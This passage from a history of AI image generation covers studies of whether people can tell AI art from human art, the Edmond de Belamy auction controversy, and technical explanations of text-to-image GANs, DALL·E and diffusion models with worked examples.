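Later studies had more participants and used pictures of people and objects, though most of these pictures came from text-to-image systems instead of GANs. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyses the largest, an online test by the blog Astral Codex Ten. In late 2024, 11,123 people judged 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and the median participant got 60% right. In *Judging AI-generated paintings* (Huang, Shen and Gan, 2026), 356 people saw six paintings, each beside an AI-generated counterpart, and picked out the AI version 54.9% of the time. Accuracy varied widely between pairs, and in two of the six most people (60% and 67%) mistook the human painting for the AI one.

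Viewers can tell AI pictures from human ones slightly better than by guessing, but the result depends heavily on which pictures the researchers pick, a weakness the CAN tests share. Pictures that are easy to recognise as AI-made can still be well liked. In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025), Van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues matched 50 lesser-known works by famous painters with pictures from DALL·E 2, a text-to-image system released in 2022. One group of students spotted the AI picture more often than chance, while another group, who knew nothing about the pictures' origins, preferred the AI ones. The AI pictures the second group liked best tended to be the ones the first group found easiest to spot.

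In the Astral Codex Ten test, people were 22 percentage points more likely to credit a picture to a human if it was their favourite, whether it was AI-generated or made by a human. Elgammal and colleagues had found only a weak link between liking a picture and crediting it to an artist, but they tested far fewer people. Reviewing earlier research, Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) note in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* that experts guess better than non-experts but tend to label unusual or abstract human art as AI-generated. A similar suspicion among ordinary viewers could explain why so few of the Art Basel works passed as human.

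Artists are much more critical of imitations of their own work. In *The Art That Poses Back* (Dinu, Mihail and colleagues, 2026), twelve artists gave ChatGPT's imitations an average of 3.58 out of 10 for recognisable style and 4.83 for artistic value.

### The sale of *Edmond de Belamy*

On 25 October 2018, Christie's in New York sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a blurry portrait of a man in a dark coat, to an anonymous phone bidder for $432,500 with fees. The estimate had been $7,000 to $10,000, and a work by Roy Lichtenstein sold for $87,500 in the same auction. The portrait was a print on canvas in a gilded frame, with the minimax formula from the 2014 GAN paper in place of a signature. Obvious, a Paris collective of three 25-year-olds, Hugo Caselles-Dupré, Pierre Fautrel and Gauthier Vernier, made it. Caselles-Dupré told Christie's that they had trained the system on 15,000 portraits from the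 14th to the 20th century. The picture was one of eleven portraits of an invented family, whose name plays on "bel ami", a rough French translation of the surname of Ian Goodfellow, the GAN paper's first author.

Obvious had promoted the series with the motto "creativity isn't only for humans", and Christie's wrote that the portrait was "not the product of a human mind". Other artists who worked with GANs objected that these claims erased the human work. Caselles-Dupré told Bailey that it had been "clumsy communication" from a time when nobody was paying attention.

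They also objected that much of the human work was Barrat's. Barrat, who was 19, had put his code for generating portraits and landscapes online under an open-source licence, along with trained networks. Around the time of the sale, he posted portraits from one of his networks next to *Edmond de Belamy* and asked whether Obvious had "really just used my network and are selling the results". Caselles-Dupré had repeatedly asked him for help with the code in late 2017 without mentioning a sale, according to the London Review of Books' *Fool the Discriminator*. In April 2018 Obvious asked for his blessing, and Barrat replied that he was "100% okay with it" and didn't need credit. He later said that he had thought it was an open-source project, and that he withdrew his permission when he saw the pictures for sale.

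According to Hyperallergic's *Christie's Sells "AI-Generated" Art for $432,500 As Controversy Swirls*, Caselles-Dupré of Obvious agreed that "there is not a big percentage that has been modified" in the code, but said that making it work had taken a lot of effort. Obvious also posted a video of its own training run and thanked Barrat as "a great influence". Christie's pointed out that Obvious had credited Barrat in a blog post, on a panel and in the sale catalogue.

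Barrat supplied most of the network code and the program that collected the portraits from WikiArt. Caselles-Dupré told Bailey that "we owe him a lot". It is less clear who trained the network. Tom White, an artist and academic in New Zealand, tested Barrat's model and got portraits that looked "suspiciously close" to the Belamy, as Smithsonian Magazine reported, but that doesn't prove that Obvious sold the output of Barrat's own trained network. Obvious contributed the selection, print, frame, signature and family tree.

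Klingemann estimated in Dobush's *There's Brewing Drama Behind That AI-Generated Painting Christie's Sold for $432,500* (2018) that Barrat had done about 90% of the work. He wondered why Obvious hadn't presented the portrait as a readymade, Marcel Duchamp's term for an ordinary object that an artist declares to be art. Barrat probably had no legal claim to the money because of the open-source licence. He told Bailey that he didn't care much about credit, and minded more that an "uninspired low-res GAN generation" was getting the publicity instead of artists such as Helena Sarin, who trains networks to build on her own sketches.

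### The market after Belamy

The Belamy price did not become the norm for AI art. On 6 March 2019 Sotheby's in London sold an edition of Klingemann's *Memories of Passersby I* for £40,000 with fees, about $51,000, after little more than a minute of bidding. Artnet News called the sale an anticlimax. Klingemann was far better known in the field than Obvious, so the Belamy buyer was probably paying largely for the work's status as a first and the publicity around it.

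Christie's held an auction devoted entirely to AI art, *Augmented Intelligence*, from 20 February to 5 March 2025. Raubo (2025), in *Real artists have nothing to fear from AI*, described it as the first major sale of its kind and one of a series of headline-seeking sales by the auction house. It brought in about $729,000, less than twice the price of the Belamy portrait. Museums have shown a steadier interest in GAN art. M+ in Hong Kong owns an edition of Ridler's *Mosaic Virus*, and the Kunsthal in Rotterdam included the 2019 version in an exhibition in 2026.

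## 2015–January 2021: from captions to pictures, up to the first DALL·E

Users of BigGAN and StyleGAN couldn't type what they wanted to see. Captions are harder to work with than class labels because there is no fixed list of them, and even a detailed one leaves most of the picture undecided. A caption about pink petals, for instance, doesn't specify the background, the camera angle or the number of flowers. Researchers had been working on generating pictures from captions since 2015, at first with very small pictures.

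### alignDRAW: painting while weighing the words

Mansimov, Parisotto and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Images from Captions with Attention*, presented alignDRAW in November 2015. It is a variational autoencoder that paints a picture in 32 steps on a canvas 32 pixels wide. One network reads the caption forwards and backwards and turns each word into a list of numbers. At every step, the painting network then does three things:

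1. It scores each word for its relevance to the current step, and the program turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
2. It takes the weighted average of the words' lists.
3. From this average, some fresh random numbers and its memory of earlier steps, it produces a small patch and adds it to the canvas.

The weighting is called attention. If three words score 2, 0 and 0, the program raises e to each score and divides each result by their total, which gives the first word a weight of about 79% and the others just over 10% each.

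The Toronto team trained alignDRAW on Microsoft COCO, a collection of 82,783 photographs of everyday scenes, each with at least five captions. To check that the model used the words, they changed one word in a caption at a time. School buses in the training captions were always yellow, but alignDRAW also generated recognisable red, green and blue ones. It produced plausible pictures for captions describing scenes that could not have been photographed, such as "A stop sign is flying in blue skies". It failed to distinguish subjects with similar shapes and colours. Captions with "cat" and "dog" both produced an animal-like shape that viewers couldn't identify.

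Mansimov and colleagues also gave the model a caption and 100 photographs and used its probabilities to rank them. It put the right photograph first 3.0% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. A version without attention did so 2.8% of the time, and in both versions the right photograph typically came 31st. Attention helped diagnose mistakes (in one failed picture the model had given the word "sun" almost no weight), but by this test it hardly improved the match between pictures and captions. The pictures were also blurry, as is usual for variational autoencoders. Sharpening them with a GAN similar to LAPGAN made the ranking results considerably worse.

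### Showing the discriminator the wrong caption

A few months later Reed, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis*, built the whole system as a GAN. They started from DCGAN and gave both networks an embedding of the caption, a list of 1,024 numbers. The embedding came from a text network that they had trained to match descriptions with photographs. The generated pictures were 64 pixels wide. Most of the work used two collections, one of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and the other of 8,189 photographs of 102 kinds of flower. Each photograph had five written descriptions.

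An ordinary conditional GAN learns slowly from captions. Its discriminator sees real photographs with their own captions and generated pictures with any caption. Early in training the generated pictures look so bad that it can reject them without using the caption at all, so the generator gets no signal about whether its picture fits the text. Reed and colleagues added a third kind of example, a real photograph with the wrong caption, which the discriminator must also reject. It is trained to maximise

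log s_r + ½ [ log(1 − s_w) + log(1 − s_f) ],

where s_r is its score for a real photograph with the right caption, s_w for a real photograph with a wrong caption, and s_f for a generated picture.

This forces the discriminator to use the text. If it ignores captions, it must give a photograph the same score s whether or not the caption matches. Even if it identifies every generated picture, its objective can then be at most log ⅔ + ½ log ⅓ ≈ −0.955, at s = ⅔. A discriminator that compares the photograph with the caption can get close to 0. Once it has learned to do that, its gradients also push the generator to correct a bird's colour when it doesn't match the caption.

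When the wrong captions were the only addition to training, the birds had some of the right colours but didn't look real. Reed and colleagues got convincing birds only after they also trained the generator on averages of two captions' embeddings, which supplied many extra "captions" that nobody had to write. Flowers came out well with every version of the system. The researchers suspected that birds were harder because they have a more regular structure, which makes a fake one easier to spot.

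On COCO the GAN's pictures were sharper than alignDRAW's, but alignDRAW's changed more visibly when one word of the caption changed. The scenes looked encouraging from a distance, but up close the baseball players were blobs without clear limbs.

### StackGAN and AttnGAN

Adding layers to this network to make bigger pictures produced nonsense. *StackGAN* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2016) split the job in two, much as LAPGAN had. One GAN sketches the rough shape and colours at 64 by 64 pixels. A second takes the sketch and the caption, corrects mistakes and adds detail at 256 by 256. In one case, the second GAN corrected a bird's crown from blue to the reddish brown described in the caption.

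StackGAN also uses a technique from variational autoencoders. For each caption, it draws a random list of numbers from a bell curve whose centre and spread depend on the embedding, rather than passing on the fixed embedding itself. The generator gets many slight variations of each caption, which helps when there are few captions to learn from. On birds, the full system had an Inception score of 3.70, against 2.88 for Reed and colleagues' GAN. The score was 3.31 without the random variations and 3.45 without using the caption a second time. Ten people ranked bird images from three systems, giving StackGAN an average rank of 1.37 and the older GAN 2.81.

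Both GANs compressed the caption into a single list of numbers, which loses detail. *AttnGAN* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) brought back attention to individual words. It makes a picture at 64 pixels, then enlarges it to 128 and 256, and at each enlargement every region takes its own weighted average of the words. A region where a wing is forming can give most weight to "black" and "wings", while one on the belly gives most weight to "white". The generator is also trained to make pictures that score well on a separate network, which measures how closely a picture's regions match a caption's words.

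The reported Inception score on COCO rose from 9.58 to 25.89, but it is doubtful how much this means. *Text to Image Generation with Semantic-Spatial Aware GAN* (2021) left the score out of its own COCO comparison because three earlier studies had found that it fails completely there. Xu and colleagues could also match a COCO picture to its caption among 100 candidates 85% of the time, but they used the same matching network that had trained the generator, so the result is probably inflated. The Inception score on birds rose less, from 3.82 to 4.36, and some of the birds had several heads or tails.

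All these systems depended on small collections of captioned pictures. A model trained on birds could only draw birds, and COCO, the broadest collection, had about 80,000 training photographs. Researchers mostly refined the networks over the following years. OpenAI later tried a much larger network and dataset instead, which required a different way of representing pictures.

### Turning a picture into tokens

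Language models generate text by predicting one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. By 2020 the best of them were transformers, of which OpenAI's GPT-3 was the best known. Transformers are built from layers of attention, in which each token takes a weighted average of information from the tokens before it. The same method could in principle generate a picture pixel by pixel, but a plain transformer's computation grows with the square of the sequence's length. A 256 by 256 colour picture consists of 196,608 numbers, so each layer would have to process about 39 billion pairs.

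The solution was to give pictures their own vocabulary. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the VQ-VAE, an autoencoder whose codes come from a fixed, learned list called a codebook. The encoder turns a picture into a grid of short lists of numbers, and the program replaces each list with the nearest entry in the codebook. Suppose the codebook has the entries (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the encoder outputs (0.9, 0.3) for one patch. The squared distances are 0.90, 0.10 and 3.70, so the program chooses the second entry and stores only its number, 2, which is an image token. The decoder looks up the entries and rebuilds the picture from them.

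Choosing the nearest entry is a jump, so it has no useful gradient. During training the program copies the gradient from the decoder's input straight to the encoder's output, as though the replacement had not happened. The loss has three parts:

reconstruction error + ‖sg[z] − e‖² + ¼ ‖z − sg[e]‖²

Here z is the encoder's output, e is the chosen codebook entry, and sg means the program treats the value in brackets as a constant. The second term moves the entry towards the encoder's output. The third keeps the encoder's output close to the entry.

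With 512 entries, each token takes 9 bits. A picture of 128 by 128 pixels became a grid of 32 by 32 tokens, which took up about 43 times fewer bits than the original, and the rebuilt pictures looked only slightly blurrier. To make new pictures, van den Oord and colleagues trained a second, convolutional network to predict each token from the earlier ones.

Predicting tokens avoids the grey pixels that a squared error produces. If a strand of hair is equally likely to be black or white, the network gives each option a probability of 50%, and the program picks one at random. All later tokens depend on that choice, so the rest of the strand can match it. Shirvani lists stable training as an advantage of this approach, because the network only has to raise the probability of real sequences and doesn't compete against a second network. However, generation is slow.

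The remaining blur came from the autoencoder. *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, December 2020) addressed this by training the autoencoder partly as a GAN. The resulting model, VQGAN, replaced the squared error with a loss on a recognition network's activations, as the fast style-transfer networks had done, and added a discriminator that judged patches, as in pix2pix. Since the decoder now had to produce convincing texture, each token could cover a larger patch. A grid of 16 by 16 tokens was enough for a picture 256 pixels wide, and a transformer with 307 million parameters (weights) learned to predict the tokens.

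Esser and colleagues also compared the transformer with a leading convolutional network on the same tokens. Given equal training time, the transformer assigned higher probabilities to real pictures in all five tests. To make larger pictures, they slid a window over the grid so that each prediction used only nearby tokens. One result was a landscape 1,280 pixels wide. Users could control the output with a class or a layout map, but not yet with a caption.

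### How the first DALL·E worked

OpenAI announced DALL·E on 5 January 2021, a few weeks after VQGAN appeared. The name combines Salvador Dalí with WALL·E, the robot in the Pixar film. OpenAI's announcement, *DALL·E* (2021), described it as a 12-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that generates pictures from text. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021) gave the details the next month.

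OpenAI trained the system in two stages. In the first, it trained an autoencoder like the VQ-VAE, with a codebook of 8,192 entries, that turned each 256 by 256 pixel picture into a 32 by 32 grid of tokens. Training began with soft mixtures of codebook entries and gradually sharpened them into single choices, whereas the VQ-VAE copied gradients past the step where an entry is chosen.

Each token takes 13 bits, since 8,192 is 2 to the power of 13. The table compares the storage needed with that of the uncompressed picture and of VQGAN, which used 1,024 entries.

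| 256 by 256 colour picture | Elements | Bits per element | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 196,608 | 8 | 1,572,864 |
| DALL·E | 1,024 | 13 | 13,312 |
| VQGAN | 256 | 10 | 2,560 |

DALL·E's tokens take up about 118 times less space than the pixels. The sequence is also 192 times shorter, so a plain transformer layer would have about 1 million pairs to process instead of 39 billion. Pictures rebuilt from the tokens kept their main features, but cat fur, shop writing and thin lines in drawings could come out distorted. DALL·E's autoencoder had no discriminator to push it towards convincing texture.

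The second stage was the transformer. For each training pair, the program put up to 256 text tokens, from a vocabulary of 16,384, in front of the 1,024 image tokens, and the network learned to predict the whole sequence from start to finish. Each image token could draw on the entire caption, but in any one layer only on certain earlier image tokens, such as those in the same column, which cut the work further. When a user types a prompt, the text tokens are already given, and the network continues the sequence:

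p(picture | prompt) = p(t₁ | prompt) × p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × p(t₁₀₂₄ | prompt, t₁, …, t₁₀₂₃)

The program draws each token at random from the predicted probabilities, and the decoder then turns the finished grid into pixels.

The training data were 250 million pairs of pictures and text from the internet, with about 3,000 times as many pictures as COCO. OpenAI filtered out captions that were very short, not in English or mostly boilerplate. The network trained on 1,024 graphics cards for 430,000 updates of 1,024 pairs each, so training used each pair fewer than two times on average. Ramesh and colleagues found no signs of overfitting, which is when a network learns its training examples too closely to do well on new ones.

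### Picking the best of 512

For each caption, DALL·E generated 512 pictures, and CLIP, another OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a text, ranked them to select which to publish. Quality improved steadily as the number of candidates grew to 32, and more slowly after that. The transformer had to predict 524,288 image tokens to generate the 512 candidates for one published picture.

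The researchers compared DALL·E with DF-GAN, a text-to-image GAN from 2020 that had the best published scores on COCO. For each of 1,000 COCO captions, they showed five online workers a picture from each system and asked which looked more realistic and which matched the caption better. DALL·E won the majority vote on realism in 90.0% of the pairs and on matching the caption in 93.3%, although only DF-GAN had trained on COCO's captions.

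The margin is too wide to be an accident, but part of it may come from selecting the best images. Ramesh and colleagues used the best of 512 samples by default, while DF-GAN seems to have produced only one image per caption. The test therefore compares DALL·E plus CLIP with a GAN, and is weaker evidence about the transformer alone. About 21% of the COCO test photographs were also in DALL·E's training data, though without their COCO captions. Ramesh and colleagues handled this well by removing those photographs, which made no significant difference to the FID.

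The FID results were less one-sided. On COCO, DALL·E came within 2 points of the best earlier system. When the researchers slightly blurred all the pictures, including the real ones, DALL·E led by about 6 points, which fits the idea that its weakness was fine detail. On birds, it scored nearly 40 points worse than the best specialised GAN, which had been trained only on birds. DALL·E had been trained on a broad mix of images, and further training on birds might have narrowed the gap.

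### An armchair in the shape of an avocado

DALL·E's main advance was its range. Earlier systems needed a separate set of training images for each kind of subject, while DALL·E could combine things that had probably never appeared together in a photograph. The best-known example is "an armchair in the shape of an avocado". According to the captions in OpenAI's *DALL·E* announcement, the model seemed to use the shape of a halved avocado for the back of the chair and the stone for the cushion. It could also draw a tapir made of accordion, or a radish in human poses with its hands and feet in sensible places.

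Some of DALL·E's abilities surprised its makers. Given a grid whose top part was filled with tokens from a photograph of a cat, and a prompt for "the exact same cat on the top as a sketch on the bottom", the model could complete the grid with a sketch of a similar cat. Tasks like this had previously needed a system such as pix2pix, trained on matching pairs of images. DALL·E did them only roughly and not every time.

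DALL·E often failed when a prompt had several parts. Given a prompt for a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, it sometimes put sweaters on both animals, and sometimes drew a hedgehog walking a smaller hedgehog. When prompted to combine a snail with a tap, it sometimes drew the two side by side. With several objects of different colours, it mixed up the colours, and its success rate fell sharply as the number of objects grew. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could turn a correct picture into a wrong one.

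OpenAI also found that repeating the caption made results more consistent, and that adding "professional high quality" before "illustration" sometimes improved them. Users of later systems spent a lot of time choosing such phrases.

OpenAI published the code for DALL·E's autoencoder but never released the transformer, so the public saw only the examples on the company's website. Two years later, researchers who wanted to test the model still had to use substitutes. *Food-500 Cap* (2023), a test of how well models handle pictures of food, used two public re-creations of DALL·E.

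### Why token prediction faded and came back

DALL·E took a lot of computation to run because its transformer had to process the tokens in order. In *Vision-centric generative AI models*, Tselepi, Sestito and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason researchers had turned to diffusion models by 2022. OpenAI used diffusion for DALL·E 2, although Google still used tokens for Parti that year.

Token prediction later became competitive again. Tselepi and colleagues point to visual autoregressive (VAR) models, which by 2024 rivalled diffusion models on ImageNet and generated pictures faster than the diffusion transformers they were compared with. In March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT an image generator based on GPT-4o, which it described as autoregressive, meaning that it produces each piece of its output from the pieces before it. The new generator replaced DALL·E 3, a diffusion model that ran as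 a separate system. Because GPT-4o also handled the conversation, a user could ask for a picture and then request changes in the same chat.

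## 2015–2021: diffusion models overtake GANs

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. The idea dates from 2015, a year after GANs, but nobody showed until 2020 that it could produce high-quality pictures. By May 2021 a diffusion model had beaten the best GANs on ImageNet.

### Destroying a picture to learn how to build one

Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, took the idea for diffusion models from physics, where a drop of ink spreads through water by many tiny random movements. They wanted a model flexible enough for real data that did not need a sum over all possible images, which is infeasible to compute. Their program repeatedly adds a little random noise to a training picture until only noise remains. A network then learns to undo the steps one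 at a time.

Each step must add very little noise, so that the reverse step follows a bell curve and the network only has to output the curve's centre and spread. This turns a hard probability problem into regression, which means fitting a function to examples. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 images, and photographs of bark and dead leaves. Their models could also clean up noisy images and fill in missing parts.

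Four years later, Song and Ermon (2019) reached a similar method by a different route in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*. They trained a network to output, for any image, the direction in which small changes to the pixels make the image more probable most quickly. Statisticians call this direction the score, which is unrelated to the Inception score. The score also avoids the impossible sum, because the sum is the same for every image and so doesn't affect the direction.

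To make a picture, the program starts from a random image x and repeats

x ← x + (δ/2) × score(x) + √δ × z,

where δ is a small step size and z is fresh noise. On its own this works badly. Realistic pictures are so rare among all possible images that the network never sees examples near a random starting point, and its directions there are unreliable. The procedure also gets proportions wrong. In a toy test with 20% of the data in one cluster and 80% in another, it produced the wrong mix even with exact scores, because the score inside a cluster is the same however large the cluster is.

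Song and Ermon fixed both problems by adding noise of many strengths to the training pictures. Strong noise spreads the data out, so the network has examples everywhere to learn from. The program starts with the scores for the strongest noise and works down to the weakest, and in the toy test this recovered the right proportions. On CIFAR-10 the method reached an Inception score of 8.87, a record for a model trained without labels, and an FID of 25.32.

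### Predicting the noise

The paper that made diffusion competitive came out in June 2020. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, usually shortened to DDPM, used 1,000 noising steps. A program doesn't have to run through them to find out what a picture looks like after step t, because one formula gives the result directly:

x_t = √a_t × x₀ + √(1 − a_t) × ε

Here x₀ is the original picture, with pixel values scaled to between −1 and 1, and ε is noise drawn from a standard bell curve, one number for each pixel value. The signal share a_t falls from almost 1 at the first step to about 0.00004 at the last.

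Take a pixel with the value 0.8, at a step where the signal share is 0.64 (roughly the 200th), and suppose the noise drawn is −0.5. The square roots of 0.64 and 0.36 are 0.8 and 0.6, so the noisy pixel is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.64 − 0.30 = 0.34.

Anyone who knows the noise can reverse this exactly: (0.34 + 0.30) / 0.8 = 0.8. The network's whole job is therefore to guess the noise. Training repeats four steps:

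1. The program picks a training picture and a random step t.
2. It draws the noise ε and mixes it with the picture by the formula above.
3. The network receives the noisy picture and the number t, and predicts the noise.
4. The program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, ‖ε − predicted noise‖².

If the network predicts noise of −0.4 for the example pixel, its squared error is 0.01, and the recovered value is (0.34 + 0.24) / 0.8 = 0.725 instead of 0.8.

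The predicted noise is also Song and Ermon's score multiplied by −√(1 − a_t). So removing noise is the same operation as moving towards more probable images, and Ho and colleagues counted this link among their main contributions.

Generation starts from pure noise and runs from step 1,000 down to step 1. At each step the network predicts the noise, and the program removes a small part of it:

x_{t−1} = ( x_t − b_t / √(1 − a_t) × predicted noise ) / √(1 − b_t) + √b_t × z

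The amount of noise added at step t, b_t, rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 over the 1,000 steps. The last term adds a little fresh noise, except at the final step. With b_t = 0.004, a correct prediction moves the example pixel only from 0.34 to about 0.344 before the fresh noise is added.

Diffusion models are trained with squared error, which made the pictures of variational autoencoders blurry, but they avoid the blur by working in many small steps. When a picture is almost all noise, the network predicts an average of every picture that could be underneath, and jumping straight to that average would give a blur. Instead, the program moves only slightly towards it, and the next prediction starts from a slightly more definite picture. Ho and colleagues saw large shapes appear first and details last. When they generated several faces from the same state at step 750, the faces shared hair colour,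 glasses and pose, although that state still looked like static.

The simple loss gave DDPM an FID of 3.17 on CIFAR-10, against 13.51 for the loss that follows strictly from the probability theory. Ho and colleagues attributed the improvement to the simple loss giving less weight to nearly clean pictures, so that the network concentrates on harder cases. DDPM's score was slightly better than the 3.26 of a StyleGAN2 variant trained without labels. GANs were still ahead on larger pictures, such as churches 256 pixels wide, where DDPM had an FID of 7.89 and StyleGAN2 had 3.86.

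### Steady training, slow sampling

Yazdani, Singh and colleagues (2025) note in *Generative AI in Depth* that a GAN learns nothing useful if either of its networks gets ahead of the other. A diffusion model trains a single network to predict the noise that the program has just added. The correct answer doesn't depend on how well the network is doing, so a falling loss means the network is improving.

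The loss also discourages mode collapse. If half the training pictures are dogs, a network that has learned only cats will predict the noise badly on half of its examples, and the loss will stay high until it learns dogs too. Even so, Ho and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a tenth for 256-pixel pictures because training seemed unstable, and it also became unstable when the network had to learn the spread of each step.

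DDPM is slower than a GAN because it needs 1,000 successive passes through its network to make a picture, while a GAN needs one. On hardware comparable to eight graphics cards, Ho and colleagues needed 300 seconds to generate a batch of 128 pictures at 256 × 256 pixels.

In October 2020, Song, Meng and Ermon introduced DDIM in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, a way to skip most of the steps without retraining. DDIM uses the predicted noise to estimate the clean picture, then mixes that estimate with the same predicted noise at a much lower noise level. In the example, the estimate is 0.8 and the noise −0.5. Jumping to a signal share of 0.81 gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.436 × (−0.5), or about 0.50. The program adds no fresh noise, so a given starting noise always leads to the same picture. Song and colleagues reported good pictures 10 to 50 times faster than with DDPM. About 50 steps is typical,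 according to the appendix of *MAGiDiff* (2026), which applies diffusion to magnetic fields on the Sun.

### Steering with a classifier

In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) suspected that diffusion models had still lagged behind GANs on ImageNet because researchers had spent years refining GAN designs and because GANs could give up variety for quality, as BigGAN did with its truncation trick.

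The two OpenAI researchers first modified the network, a U-Net, which shrinks the picture and enlarges it again, with shortcuts between matching sizes. They added more attention and borrowed BigGAN's method of resizing. They also kept a layer that, much like StyleGAN's styles, rescales the activations using values computed from the step number and the class. Replacing this layer with the one from DDPM worsened the FID from 13.06 to 15.08.

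Giving up variety was harder. The obvious method, using less random noise during generation, only made the pictures smooth and blurry. Dhariwal and Nichol turned instead to classifier guidance, building on a suggestion in the 2015 paper. They trained an ordinary image classifier, but on noisy pictures, because that is what it has to judge during generation. At each step, backpropagation through the classifier gives the pixel changes that would make the chosen class more likely, and the program shifts the predicted noise accordingly:

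guided noise = predicted noise − s × √(1 − a_t) × gradient of log p(class | x_t)

Classifier guidance uses the pixel gradient that Simonyan and colleagues used in 2013 to generate images with a frozen classifier, but adds a diffusion model that keeps the result close to a real photograph.

The scale s was important. Dhariwal and Nichol first tried classifier guidance on a diffusion model trained without labels. At s = 1, the classifier assigned the images about a 50% probability of belonging to the right class, but they didn't look like members of it. At s = 10, the probability rose to nearly 100%, the corgis were recognizable, and the FID fell from 33.0 to 12.0.

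### The comparison with BigGAN

FID mixes quality and variety, so Dhariwal and Nichol also reported two separate measures. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of the real ones, and recall is the share of real pictures that fall within the range of the generated ones. Recall therefore measures how much of the data a model covers. These are the results on ImageNet at 256 pixels, for diffusion models trained with labels:

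| Model | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | 6.95 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Diffusion, no guidance | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Diffusion, s = 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Diffusion, s = 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Diffusion, guided, only 25 steps | 5.44 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

The guided diffusion model had a better FID than BigGAN and covered far more of the data. BigGAN's samples showed the tench, a kind of fish, in an angler's hands, while the diffusion model's samples also showed the fish alone. They also included single flamingos and close-ups of ostrich heads, which were missing from BigGAN's samples.

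"Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis" slightly overstates the results in this table. Without guidance, the diffusion model has a worse FID than BigGAN, and where the diffusion model wins on FID, BigGAN still has higher precision. Dhariwal and Nichol acknowledged that above a certain precision, the GAN offers a better trade-off between precision and recall. At 512 pixels, the diffusion model's lead in FID was small, 7.72 against 8.43. The comparison did not include human judges.

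The tests on single subjects, which used no labels or guidance, are better evidence. The diffusion model had a lower FID than StyleGAN2 on both horses (2.57 against 3.84) and cats (5.57 against 7.25). This advantage was not simply the result of more computing. A two-stage version, which made a 64-pixel picture and enlarged it with a second diffusion model, reached 4.93 on ImageNet after the equivalent of 126 days on one graphics card, compared with an estimated 128 to 256 days for BigGAN-deep.

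GANs are still smaller as well as faster than diffusion models. Tselepi and colleagues cite a GAN with 9.4 million parameters that scores 2.64 on CIFAR-10, while diffusion models need three to twelve times as many for a similar result.

### Guidance without a classifier

Classifier guidance pushes generated images toward those an image classifier scores highly. FID and the Inception score also rely on an image classifier, so guidance may have raised these scores without making the images better. Ho and Salimans (2022) set out to get the same effect without a classifier in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, first presented at a workshop in 2021.

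Their change to training takes one line of code. For a random 10% or 20% of the examples, the program hides the label, so the same network learns to predict noise with a label and without one. During generation the network makes both predictions at every step, and the program combines them:

guided noise = (1 + w) × prediction with label − w × prediction without label

Many later systems write the same formula with a scale s = 1 + w, as *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) does:

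guided noise = prediction without + s × (prediction with − prediction without)

The label can be a caption, in which case an empty caption serves as the missing label. Suppose that for one pixel the network predicts noise of 0.2 without the text and 0.3 with it. At a scale of 7.5, the program uses

0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.95.

The text changed the prediction by only 0.1, but guidance multiplies that change by 7.5, so the result lies well outside the predictions made with and without the text.

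Guidance reduces variety. In theory, it multiplies the probability of each picture by p(class | picture)^w, so it favours pictures that clearly belong to their class. For example, a classifier might correctly label the typical half of a model's malamutes with 90% confidence and the unusual half with 60%. With w = 1, the unusual dogs fall from 50% of the output to 40%. With w = 6.5, which is a guidance scale of 7.5, they fall to about 7%.

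Ho and Salimans measured the effect on ImageNet at 128 pixels, using 256 steps:

| w | Scale | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improves both the Inception score and FID. With more guidance, the Inception score keeps rising, far beyond the score of about 166 for real photographs, while FID gets much worse. Strongly guided pictures also have oversaturated colours. Ho and Salimans warned that the loss of variety could do harm where some parts of the data are already underrepresented.

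Classifier-free guidance reached a best FID of 2.43, beating the 2.97 of Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier-guided model. This largely settles the doubt about whether guidance improves scores only by fooling the classifier. The comparison isn't quite fair on speed, because classifier-free guidance makes two passes through the network at each step. With half as many steps, and so about the same amount of computation, its FID was 3.04, slightly worse than classifier guidance.

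Classifier-free guidance became the usual choice for text-to-image systems. A classifier can recognize only a fixed list of classes and, according to *Generative Models* (2026), can ignore most of a picture as long as it gets the label right. A diffusion model has to account for the whole picture.

### Why the pictures are new

The training loss has a strange property: a network that minimised it perfectly would be useless. For a finite set of training pictures x₁, x₂ and so on, the perfect estimate of the clean picture is a weighted average of them, with weights proportional to

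exp( −‖x_t − √a_t × xᵢ‖² / (2(1 − a_t)) ).

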